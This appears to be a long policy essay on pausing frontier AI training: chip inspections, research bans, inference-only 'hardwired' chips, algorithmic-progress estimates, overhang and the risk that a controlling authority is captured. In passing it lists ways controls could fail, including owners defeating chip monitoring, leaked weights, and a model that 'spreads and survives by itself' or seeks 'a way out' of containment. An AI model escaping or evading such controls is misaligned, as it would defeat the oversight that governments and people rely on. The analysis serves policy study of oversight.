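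The MIRI draft starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten add cameras that nobody can alter unnoticed, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features inside the chips. Inspectors could also repeat some of the work an owner declared and compare the results. If they were still in doubt, they could switch the chips off and check that the chips stayed off.

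Inspectors have a reasonable chance of recognising a large training run, because training a model uses hardware differently from running one. During training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one piece at a time, and the chip spends most of this phase waiting for data from memory, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains. These differences should show up in measurements of network traffic and power use.

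The methods for checking chips are still immature. Fithian says engineers can already check whether an owner has set up chips in a way that makes training difficult, but he expects the tools to take some time to become reliable. Scher and colleagues note that remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner could refuse to install the software these checks need. They conclude that inspectors must know where the chips are and be able to reach them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether measurements from outside a chip could cover every chip model that lacks built-in security.

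A blunter rule would be easier to police. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the US government could require AI companies to use all their compute on inference for customers. Any training would then break the law, so inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones. The paper proposes this only as a stopgap. Taken literally, the rule would leave those companies no compute for safety research.

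The hardest thing to check would be what people ask a model to do. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. The same model on the same chips may help with medical software or help to design a better AI system. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would have to read the work itself, which customers and companies would resist.

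### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that governments should normally leave research alone. They make an exception because a limit on compute would not stop developers from improving AI through better methods. Steady improvement would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find, until even home computers became a concern. A single discovery could also shrink them suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than neural networks do.

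The ban would cover research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would help people evade inspectors. It would not cover specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. To detect it, governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Developers who received approval for a medium-sized run might have to choose from a list of permitted methods, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing illegal research.

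All these checks let inspectors review methods and data only on chips they already monitor, so they would miss a discovery both made and used in a secret data centre, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). AI systems that can do research themselves make this problem worse, because running a model takes relatively few chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep that many chips without supervision, so a small group could use a capable model for forbidden research.

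Inspectors would learn more if they worked inside the AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors could enter the laboratories and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. This would let them enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. However, officials from a rival power would be able to see inside each country's companies. The scheme also wouldn't cover laboratories the inspectors didn't know about.

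Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. But a nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, whereas a better training method may fit on a few pages and draw on mathematics studied for many other reasons. The research ban is therefore the least enforceable part of the treaty. Governments could omit it from a pause of a year or two with little loss, but the decades-long treaty that MIRI wants depends on it.

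### Branwen's argument about chip factories

Even perfect inspections could not stop a government from openly abandoning the treaty, expelling the inspectors and starting training at once, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips running so that people could go on using existing AI. They estimate that if countries had instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene.

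Gwern Branwen examined the supply of chips in *Slowing Moore's Law*, long before large language models existed. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. By his figures, a new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and later projects cost more than $10 billion. As factories became more expensive, companies dropped out. About 20 companies could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest.

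He did not expect restrictions to drive production into small hidden workshops. Chip companies improve their chips and cut costs mainly by producing in enormous numbers, so a small producer would fall further behind with each generation. Governments could shut down such factories through regulation or, if necessary, military force, but he argued that terrorists could not. He declined to recommend the policy because slower growth prolongs poverty, and "poverty kills".

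Readers challenged Branwen's economics. One argued that wealthy customers would pay ten times as much for a processor if nothing cheaper were available, giving investors good reason to build new factories. Branwen replied that such prices would be catastrophic for large data centres, and that Intel's most expensive processor sold for only about $1,050. Another reader observed that investors care about future profits and would replace a lost factory unless they expected to lose the next one too. Others worried that slower computing would weaken humanity's defences against disease and other threats. Some readers mistook the essay for a call to sabotage, so Branwen rewrote the opening to make clear that terrorism would not work.

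Both sides were partly right. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply despite high prices. But the industry has become even more concentrated than Branwen described, and nobody can quickly replace ASML's chip-printing machines. *AI Breakout Time* points out that a competitor would first have to develop the lasers and optics, each of which has its own suppliers and specialists. Officials can also track the sale of a $400 million machine more easily than the sale of a $40,000 chip.

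These controls affect only future chips, so governments would still need inspectors for the existing ones. A complete halt to production would also stop the growth of ordinary AI services, which need more chips as they gain customers. The hardwired pause is meant to avoid that problem.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to pause the training of frontier models for about ten years. Their plan has four steps:

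1. Governments halt the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. They register nearly all existing chips, and inspectors check that nobody uses them for such training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. Co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a column by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, adds an exception for science. Researchers could use training-capable chips at internationally governed sites if they declared their work and did it openly. These sites could give safety researchers the compute that a simple ban on training would take away.

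The plan's main advantage over the MIRI draft comes after the old chips are gone. A government that abandoned the agreement would then have many chips, but it could not use them to train a new frontier model. Krueger adds that thieves and smugglers could not either. The government would have to manufacture training-capable chips again, so countries with advanced chip factories would remain the main concern. During the first years, however, the plan has the same weaknesses as the MIRI draft, because the old chips still exist and inspectors have to find them and check how their owners use them.

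### What makes a chip unfit for training?

A chip runs a model by multiplying inputs by fixed weights. Training also requires it to calculate how each weight should change, store many intermediate results, and write the new weights to memory, all in coordination with thousands of other chips. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training requires, and that designers could also make it block any model that had not passed safety standards.

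The most secure option is to build the weights into the circuits, where nobody can alter them. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made such a chip, the HC1. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with eight billion weights, and draws about 200 watts. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200 (AI Central, *Hardwired*). Independent engineers had not published tests of these figures. AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas (Nexithon Technologies, *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet*, 2026).

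Frontier models are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips, which would have to work together. Taalas has shown that hardwiring works for a small model, but the hardwired pause would require it to work for large ones.

The owner of a chip with permanent weights cannot repair or replace the model without buying a new chip, as ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* notes. The HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, but they can change only so much. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday observe that companies avoid model-specific chips because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would end that turnover, so the commercial problem would shrink, but the safety problem would remain. If somebody discovered that an approved model could help design a biological weapon,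 operators could filter its inputs and outputs or switch it off, but they could not retrain it.

This design could make inspections easier, though. The HC1 needs neither the high-bandwidth memory nor the advanced packaging used in today's leading AI chips. If inference-only chips for large models could also do without them, governments could cut off the supply of both for AI and still allow those chips. Finding either one in an AI chip at a factory would then give inspectors a simple physical sign that something was wrong.

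### Chips that specialise in inference

A less drastic chip would load its model from memory, as current chips do, but would have hardware suited only to inference. The industry already makes chips geared toward inference. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that mainstream AI chips have far more arithmetic power than they need for generating text, and too little memory. In December 2025 Nvidia bought the inference business of Groq, whose chips are designed for fast text generation, for $20 billion.

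Chips designed to be better at inference for commercial reasons can still be useful for training. Cerebras, for example, makes a giant chip that several companies use to generate text, and it can also train models. Limiting a chip's arithmetic power would slow training, but it would also slow the processing of long prompts, so companies that buy specialised chips for generating text pair them with powerful general-purpose ones. A complete replacement for today's hardware would therefore need a lot of arithmetic power, and designers would have to prevent training in some other way, such as slow connections between chips or a lock that accepts only approved models. A lock is less reliable than permanent weights, because the chip's owner has years to look for a way around it.

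American export rules have already encouraged a mild version of this separation between training and inference hardware. The rules were meant to keep China from training frontier models, and Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls the chip a loophole, because China could still buy hardware that was well suited to inference. A hardwired pause would aim to keep such hardware available. But the H20 could also train models, only more slowly, and a buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, so the plan would need a much stricter test of what counts as inference-only.

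### Would more inference defeat the purpose?

Developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it use more compute on each problem at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the main source of new abilities at the frontier, and a limit on training would not restrict it. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work if governments adopted it soon, but acknowledge that it could work less well as inference becomes more important. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

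The hardwired pause is more exposed to this problem because it would encourage companies to build cheap, fast inference chips in large numbers. Approved models could reason for longer, and many more copies could run at once. Holliday points out that the models could not use those chips to train their successors. But they could still look for better training methods, unless someone prevented it, and developers could apply the results as soon as the pause ended. The plan's safety therefore depends on which models governments approve. Approving today's strongest models would preserve the most economic value but also carry the most risk.

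### Who would pay for the new chips?

Krueger believes governments could pause AI in this way without wrecking the American economy, because businesses would keep the AI services they already use. That is plausible for cloud companies, which could keep earning money from inference. Investors who paid for the prospect of much better models would lose more than cloud companies would.

Replacing the old chips would also be expensive. If 16 H100s cost $500,000, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost around $600 billion. This rough estimate is probably too high, since newer chips offer more performance for the money. Owners would lose less if they could use their chips until they wore out, but that would leave more training-capable hardware in the world for longer.

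Designing inference-only chips for large models and manufacturing them in quantity would also take time. If governments halted production of training-capable chips before the new ones were ready, the supply of AI chips would stop growing while demand for AI services continued to rise. If they waited, manufacturers would make millions more training-capable chips.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday are also concerned that the companies that owned the approved frontier models could become privileged monopolists, since no new models would compete with theirs. They want regulators to prevent those companies from exploiting their position, for instance by overcharging customers who had no alternative.

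## How long could a lockdown hold?

A law that limits training to a fixed number of FLOP gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for much of it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a run that needs C FLOP today will need C/gᵗ after t years. A run at the legal limit of L FLOP will match today's C-FLOP run after t = ln(C/L)/ln(g) years.

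In MIRI's draft treaty, L is 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the minimum estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Methods would then have to improve 500-fold. The table also covers chips that inspectors would not see. The treaty lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Running at 40% of their peak rate, sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and one performs about 1.3 × 10²².

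| Yearly improvement in methods | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 H100s can match it in a year's work | One H100 can match it in a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | after 5.7 years | after 7.1 years | after 9.6 years |
| 6 times | after 3.5 years | after 4.4 years | after 5.9 years |
| 10 times | after 2.7 years | after 3.4 years | after 4.6 years |
| 60 times | after 1.5 years | after 1.9 years | after 2.6 years |

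These are the times until people could reproduce today's strongest models. A more dangerous system would take longer. If AGI needed 100 times as much compute as Astra with today's methods, the times would be about four years longer at the slowest rate and one year longer at the fastest.

Governments could also lower the limit as methods improved. If the methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after about four years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall that far after two. Any further cut would require inspectors to police work that the treaty does not now cover.

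### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The low estimates come mostly from pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models released from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put it at about three or four, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

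The high estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher's analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025. He grouped the models by their average score on ten common tests. For each score, he measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. His overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

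Part of the gap arises because Scher measured how fast followers catch up with an existing level of ability, which is easier than pushing the best models further. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay giving its author's personal view, describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability using 3% of the training compute. Because distillation requires an existing stronger model, the higher rates would be a better guide during a lockdown to how soon others could copy Astra, and the lower ones to how soon a secret project could surpass it. A treaty that kept existing models in service would also leave them available for copying.

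The estimates also rest on little data. Scher's rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, each based on two to eight models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that two unusually wasteful models were responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of ability.

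Other methods give results in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to test scores, then checks the result by looking for individual models that match older ones with less compute. Epoch AI lists the paper's main result as sixfold a year and the direct check as tenfold, with individual comparisons ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

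If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain part of this. Another explanation, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that some methods help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP as the older design it replaced, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could then have come from two changes whose value grew as companies used more compute. If so, a cap on training would slow the progress that weakens it, because runs below the cap would miss the gains that come with size. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending their trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

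### Would research slow down without more compute?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lockdown should slow algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a sense of how much. It tracks the arrival of an automated coder, meaning an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company, and then of superintelligence. One forecaster ran it with different dates for an end to the growth of compute for training and experiments:

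| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |

The forecaster attributed the nine-year delay to slower progress in methods and an end to growth in training runs. In the model, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as effective, while 100 times as much programming labour makes it only two or three times as effective. Compute for experiments has also grown faster than the workforce, so it accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, progress in methods averages about half its former pace over the first 12 years as it falls gradually towards 30%. Training runs stop growing too, which halves the overall pace again, to about a quarter. The progress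 that would have taken three years, from 2027 to 2030, therefore takes 12.

A halt at the start of 2029 delays the automated coder by only about one year, because it stops new compute but leaves what companies have already installed. The closer the automated coder is when compute growth stops, the less time a halt gains. The run assumes that the automated coder is still three years away in 2027. If it is actually one year away then, a halt at the start of 2027 would probably gain closer to one year than nine.

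Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the same link with two equations. They measure ability by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Three researchers built a model that relates AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, to training compute, the efficiency of methods, and compute for experiments. The model also accounts for how much extra experiments help and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this the researchers derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too. OpenAI expects its spending on compute to grow more slowly after about 2028.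 In the model, that slowdown alone delays the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

The second equation also implies that if compute for experiments stays flat, methods keep improving, but ever more slowly. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g, it follows A^β = 1 + βgt. At an initial rate of threefold a year (g = 1.1), the 500-fold improvement in the first table would take 11 years if β is 0.2 and 39 years if β is 0.5, compared with 5.7 years if the rate stayed constant. Both values of β are invented, but they show how much the life of a lockdown depends on β, which nobody knows well.

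Whitfill and two colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same methods and differ only in compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, but the researchers do not consider two families decisive. They also assume that only compute limits research, which rules out rapid progress by AI researchers on a fixed number of chips.

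History gives less reason to expect a large slowdown. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI traced 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them and estimated how much compute each had needed. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, and a quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36.

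Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. He left out failed attempts and most of the later tests at larger scale, so a cap would have hindered research more often than his figures suggest. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. The compute used per innovation has also grown by about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would start to limit research.

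Barnett's result is compatible with the AI Futures run because he counted the discoveries a cap would have allowed, not how long they would have taken. A team with eight chips can have a good idea, but it tests fewer ideas a year than a team with 10,000. The transformer also shows that a small experiment can produce a method whose main benefits appear only in large training runs. People could find such methods during a lockdown and leave them unused until large runs resumed.

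All these estimates could fail if AI systems take over the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether more research labour can make up for a lack of compute. In one version of its model, it largely can. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human labour could also hold research back if AI agents can do only part of it.

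Epoch AI's essay leans towards compute being a serious bottleneck, but gives about a 15% chance that methods improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI automates AI research. One H100 could then reproduce a model like Astra within a year, which would make limits on chips useless. A cap on compute would make such a jump less likely, but it would have to be in place before AI research is automated.

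### How governments could lose the option

Better methods are only one way in which a lockdown could become impossible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes 15 such pathways in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Existing chips spread too widely to find; chip production spreads to more places | |
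| Limits on training | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model spreads and survives by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or countries go to war | |

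A change of government or a frightening accident could remove most of the political obstacles. The five changes in the last column all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and nobody can reliably take back.

This is also why training is much easier to restrict than inference, which needs only a few chips. The weights of the largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers save many copies of a model during training, so they could not prove to another country that they had destroyed every copy of a dangerous one. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

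### Should governments wait for clearer evidence?

Barnett argues against waiting because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself. He recommends measures that would keep a lockdown possible without starting one. Governments would require new chips to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit the spread of chip-making equipment. They would also pay for better monitoring technology, make developers report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China.

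This is a strong case for preparation. Registering chips in 2027 would not commit a government to a lockdown in 2029, but losing track of them may make one impossible. A lockdown has become easier in one respect, however. The five largest owners held a greater share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 than in early 2024, which makes most of it easier to find. Barnett replies that the absolute number of chips outside the big data centres matters more than their share, because a secret training run needs only a certain number of them.

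The case for starting a lockdown early is weaker, because a lockdown costs much more than a register and the evidence of danger may improve. But a lockdown that starts later gives fewer years of delay than the first table shows. Methods improve whether or not a lockdown is in force, and they improve faster while researchers have all the compute they want. In the AI Futures run, postponing the halt by two years removes about eight of the nine years of delay. Bostrom's advice to pause late works only if governments are still able to pause then, so people who accept it have at least as much reason as Barnett to want the preparations made now.

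### Would AI jump ahead when the lockdown ended?

Opponents of a pause often warn of overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips. At the recent rate of growth, the world would have 11 times as much AI compute when the ban ended. If training methods had also improved threefold each year, the first new training runs could be effectively about 100 times as large as the last ones before the ban. Companies would then make about two years' worth of progress in a few months. Safety researchers would have less time to study each level of ability, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

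AI would still be no further ahead on any given date than without the ban. The danger is the speed of the change. A ban therefore does harm overall only if the loss of gradual progress outweighs what researchers learn during the wait.

A halt to chip production removes the largest part of the overhang. With no new chips, the 100-fold jump in the example shrinks to nine-fold at most, and to less if methods improve more slowly without new compute. After the halt, factories would have to build up the supply again, which would spread the growth over years. The hardwired pause has a similar effect, since the accumulated chips would be of little use for training.

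Other things would still accumulate under any lockdown:

- Methods. Barnett's figures suggest that researchers could make about half of the usual discoveries on very little hardware. Engineers could also design better chips, ready for the day when production resumed.
- Data. Companies would go on collecting conversations and building practice tasks for AI agents. If Epoch AI's essay is right that better data drives much of the progress, this stock could matter as much as new methods.
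- Money. Companies would earn revenue from existing models and could spend it on chips as soon as the law allowed.

A ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would reduce the first of these but hardly affect the other two.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for pauses that had an outside cause and were followed by rapid catch-up. It searched 135 datasets on the cost and output of technologies, along with 21 case studies. It found one partial example among several hundred graphs.

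That example was the land speed record, which stopped advancing in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables show a similar pattern, but their progress paused because the next generation of cable needed three inventions at once. Prohibition offered another test, because it banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper.

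AI Impacts suggests three reasons overhang is rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled workers leave banned fields. Banning a product also reduces demand for its inputs, which then improve more slowly.

In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, readers proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a better precedent. It limited the building of battleships between the wars, and aircraft improved in the meantime. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War, and by one reader's count it then built 27 more. The post's author replied that the available figures on fleet sizes were too unreliable to use, and that the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation. A naval historian added that the United States would have built many carriers in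 any war with Japan, with or without a treaty.

The search shows that overhang is uncommon, but it is weak evidence about a ban on AI training alone. Few governments have paused an important technology while its main input kept growing, and no input in these examples grew as fast as AI compute. AI Impacts also published a reader's objection that most technologies are limited by a lack of new ideas, whereas AI may be limited mainly by compute. The argument about falling demand is also weaker for AI, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models. The historical record is more reassuring about a halt to chip production, because compute would stop growing as well.

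### When could a lockdown end?

Supporters disagree about what should end a lockdown. The simplest proposals set a fixed period, such as the hardwired pause's ten years or so. A date is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't guarantee safety. The alternatives are Aguirre's test of knowledge and institutions, the formal proof or near-universal agreement that some campaigners demand, and Carlsmith's safety standard for each new level of ability.

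Governments would find it hard to tell whether any of these conditions, other than the date, had been met. Barnett notes that tests often miss important abilities and that nobody can convert a test result into a level of risk, and he uses this as a reason to act early. But unless the science of testing improved during the lockdown, governments would be equally unable to tell when it was safe to end it. A lockdown also forbids the systems that would provide the best evidence.

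Carlsmith's standard is the easiest to apply because it does not require anyone to judge AGI in advance. Regulators could allow a single run slightly above the limit at a supervised site, let researchers study the result, and then decide on the next step. Each step would give evidence about the next one, though a model might suddenly gain a dangerous ability between steps. Formal proof is the least practical condition, since nobody knows how to define a safe AGI mathematically.

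Biologists once ended a ban in a similar way. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences, the leading American scientific body, halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later, without waiting for proof that the whole field was safe, scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines that prohibited some kinds of experiment and allowed others with precautions. AI Impacts points out that some guidelines have since become looser, but that the rules are still stricter than before the ban. Biologists could begin again with small experiments in sealed laboratories, but developers would have a harder time containing an AI system capable enough to look for a way out.

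Better methods might also end a lockdown before its conditions were met. Supporters of compute controls have long expected this. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to let only one international body build the most advanced AI, conceded that limits on compute might stop working as models became cheaper to build. The introduction to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* estimated that such controls would work for a decade or two, until a home computer could train a dangerous model. The first table is roughly consistent with the lower end of that range if methods improve threefold a year, but not if they improve tenfold or more.

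Heim and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought governments would then have to rely on their own AI systems, more capable than those of criminals and terrorists, to detect and stop attacks. A lockdown that applied equally to everyone would leave governments without such systems when its limits failed. To avoid this, governments would have to resume supervised development some years before they expected to lose control of the chips, even if researchers were not yet satisfied that it was safe.

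## Can any authority be trusted to hold the controls?

Someone has to license the chips, direct the inspectors and decide when a lockdown ends. Many opponents think nobody should have that power. A lockdown would have to last until people could build AGI safely, which might take decades. Throughout, the authority would control a resource that banks, hospitals, armies and news organisations increasingly depend on. Opponents argue that no institution has stayed trustworthy for so long with so much to gain from abusing its position. If they are right, a lockdown might protect people from AI only by putting them under a government they could never remove.

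In some countries, courts and central banks have held great power for generations without seizing more. But legislatures could change their powers, governments appointed their members, and none commanded an army. They stayed within their limits partly because someone else could stop them. It is less clear who could stop an authority that controlled the world's AI chips.

Such an authority could fail in three ways:

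- Capture. People who want power take over the authority and use it for themselves. A president might deny chips to companies that support the opposition, or a state might secretly train AI on the chips it was supposed to guard.
- Drift. The authority keeps its name and staff but starts to serve other purposes, such as protecting favoured companies or catching ordinary criminals.
- Neglect or collapse. Officials stop enforcing the rules because of lobbying, budget cuts or fear of a rival, and dangerous training resumes.

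An authority that no government can easily abolish is well protected from lobbyists, but it is also very hard to remove if the wrong people take it over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposed treaty carries a risk of authoritarian abuse.

### Why some people accept strong controls

The philosopher Michael Huemer is sympathetic to libertarianism but finds one argument against it hard to answer. *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) explains that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper, and that people can misuse almost all of it. Eventually a single person may be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people someone will try. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they have with nuclear weapons, but this may fail once there are many of them or nobody can foresee which ones are dangerous. The remaining option he describes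 is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials. He dislikes this and asks his readers for something better. One reader replied that states are themselves an existential risk, since small groups have used them to ruin whole peoples and classes. Huemer agreed but pointed out that this objection doesn't address the danger from individuals.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argues that some inventions would devastate civilisation unless states could reliably stop individuals from misusing them and settle the most dangerous conflicts among themselves. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

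Bostrom warns that despots could use mass surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured that government, there might be no other country to show people a better way to live. The government could also become slow and bureaucratic, or drift from the public interest. Bostrom does not recommend building such a system, nor does he say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

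A lockdown could be much less intrusive, because inspectors would watch chips and factories instead of people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has explored this alternative, summed up in the title of his essay *Surveil things, not people* (2018). He argued in *Handling destructive technology* (2016) that learning to control AI only delays the day when countries must coordinate to contain dangerous technology, but is still very valuable.

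In the online discussion of that post, Christiano imagined an agency with sole access to all technology invented after 1950. Nobody else could run an AI, because the agency would control the powerful computers, the factories that make their chips and the machines those factories use. He thought the agency could do this without watching everybody, because a secret chip industry would need hundreds of people working together, and police already monitor criminal groups of that size.

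Several readers called this a nightmare. One asked how people would remove such an agency from power, and what could counterbalance it if it alone had advanced technology. Another thought governments already restrict nuclear technology in much the same way without a great loss of liberty. Others replied that North Korea had built nuclear weapons anyway. Christiano said he was describing what was possible, not what he wanted, and that a democracy can enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. A democracy can do that, but anyone proposing a lockdown still has to explain how people could remove the authority and who could resist it.

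### How much risk of capture is too much?

Suppose the chance that someone captures the authority is the same each year. If it is c, the chance of capture within t years is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ. This gives:

| Yearly chance of capture | Within 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

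Suppose that a ten-year lockdown lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that the yearly chance of capture is 2%. If people could eventually reverse every capture, the lockdown would do serious harm but would still make the worst outcome less likely. If every capture were permanent, the lockdown would create about an 18% chance of permanent tyranny over the decade to lower the chance of catastrophe by ten points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the lockdown does more good than harm only when fewer than about 55% of captures are irreversible (10 divided by 18.3).

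The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly chance of capture is 5%, the lockdown is worthwhile only if fewer than 25% of captures are irreversible. If the chance is 0.5%, it is worthwhile even if all of them are. Some opponents think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it might include vast suffering. If such tyranny is twice as bad as an AI catastrophe, the threshold at a 2% yearly chance of capture falls from 55% to 27%.

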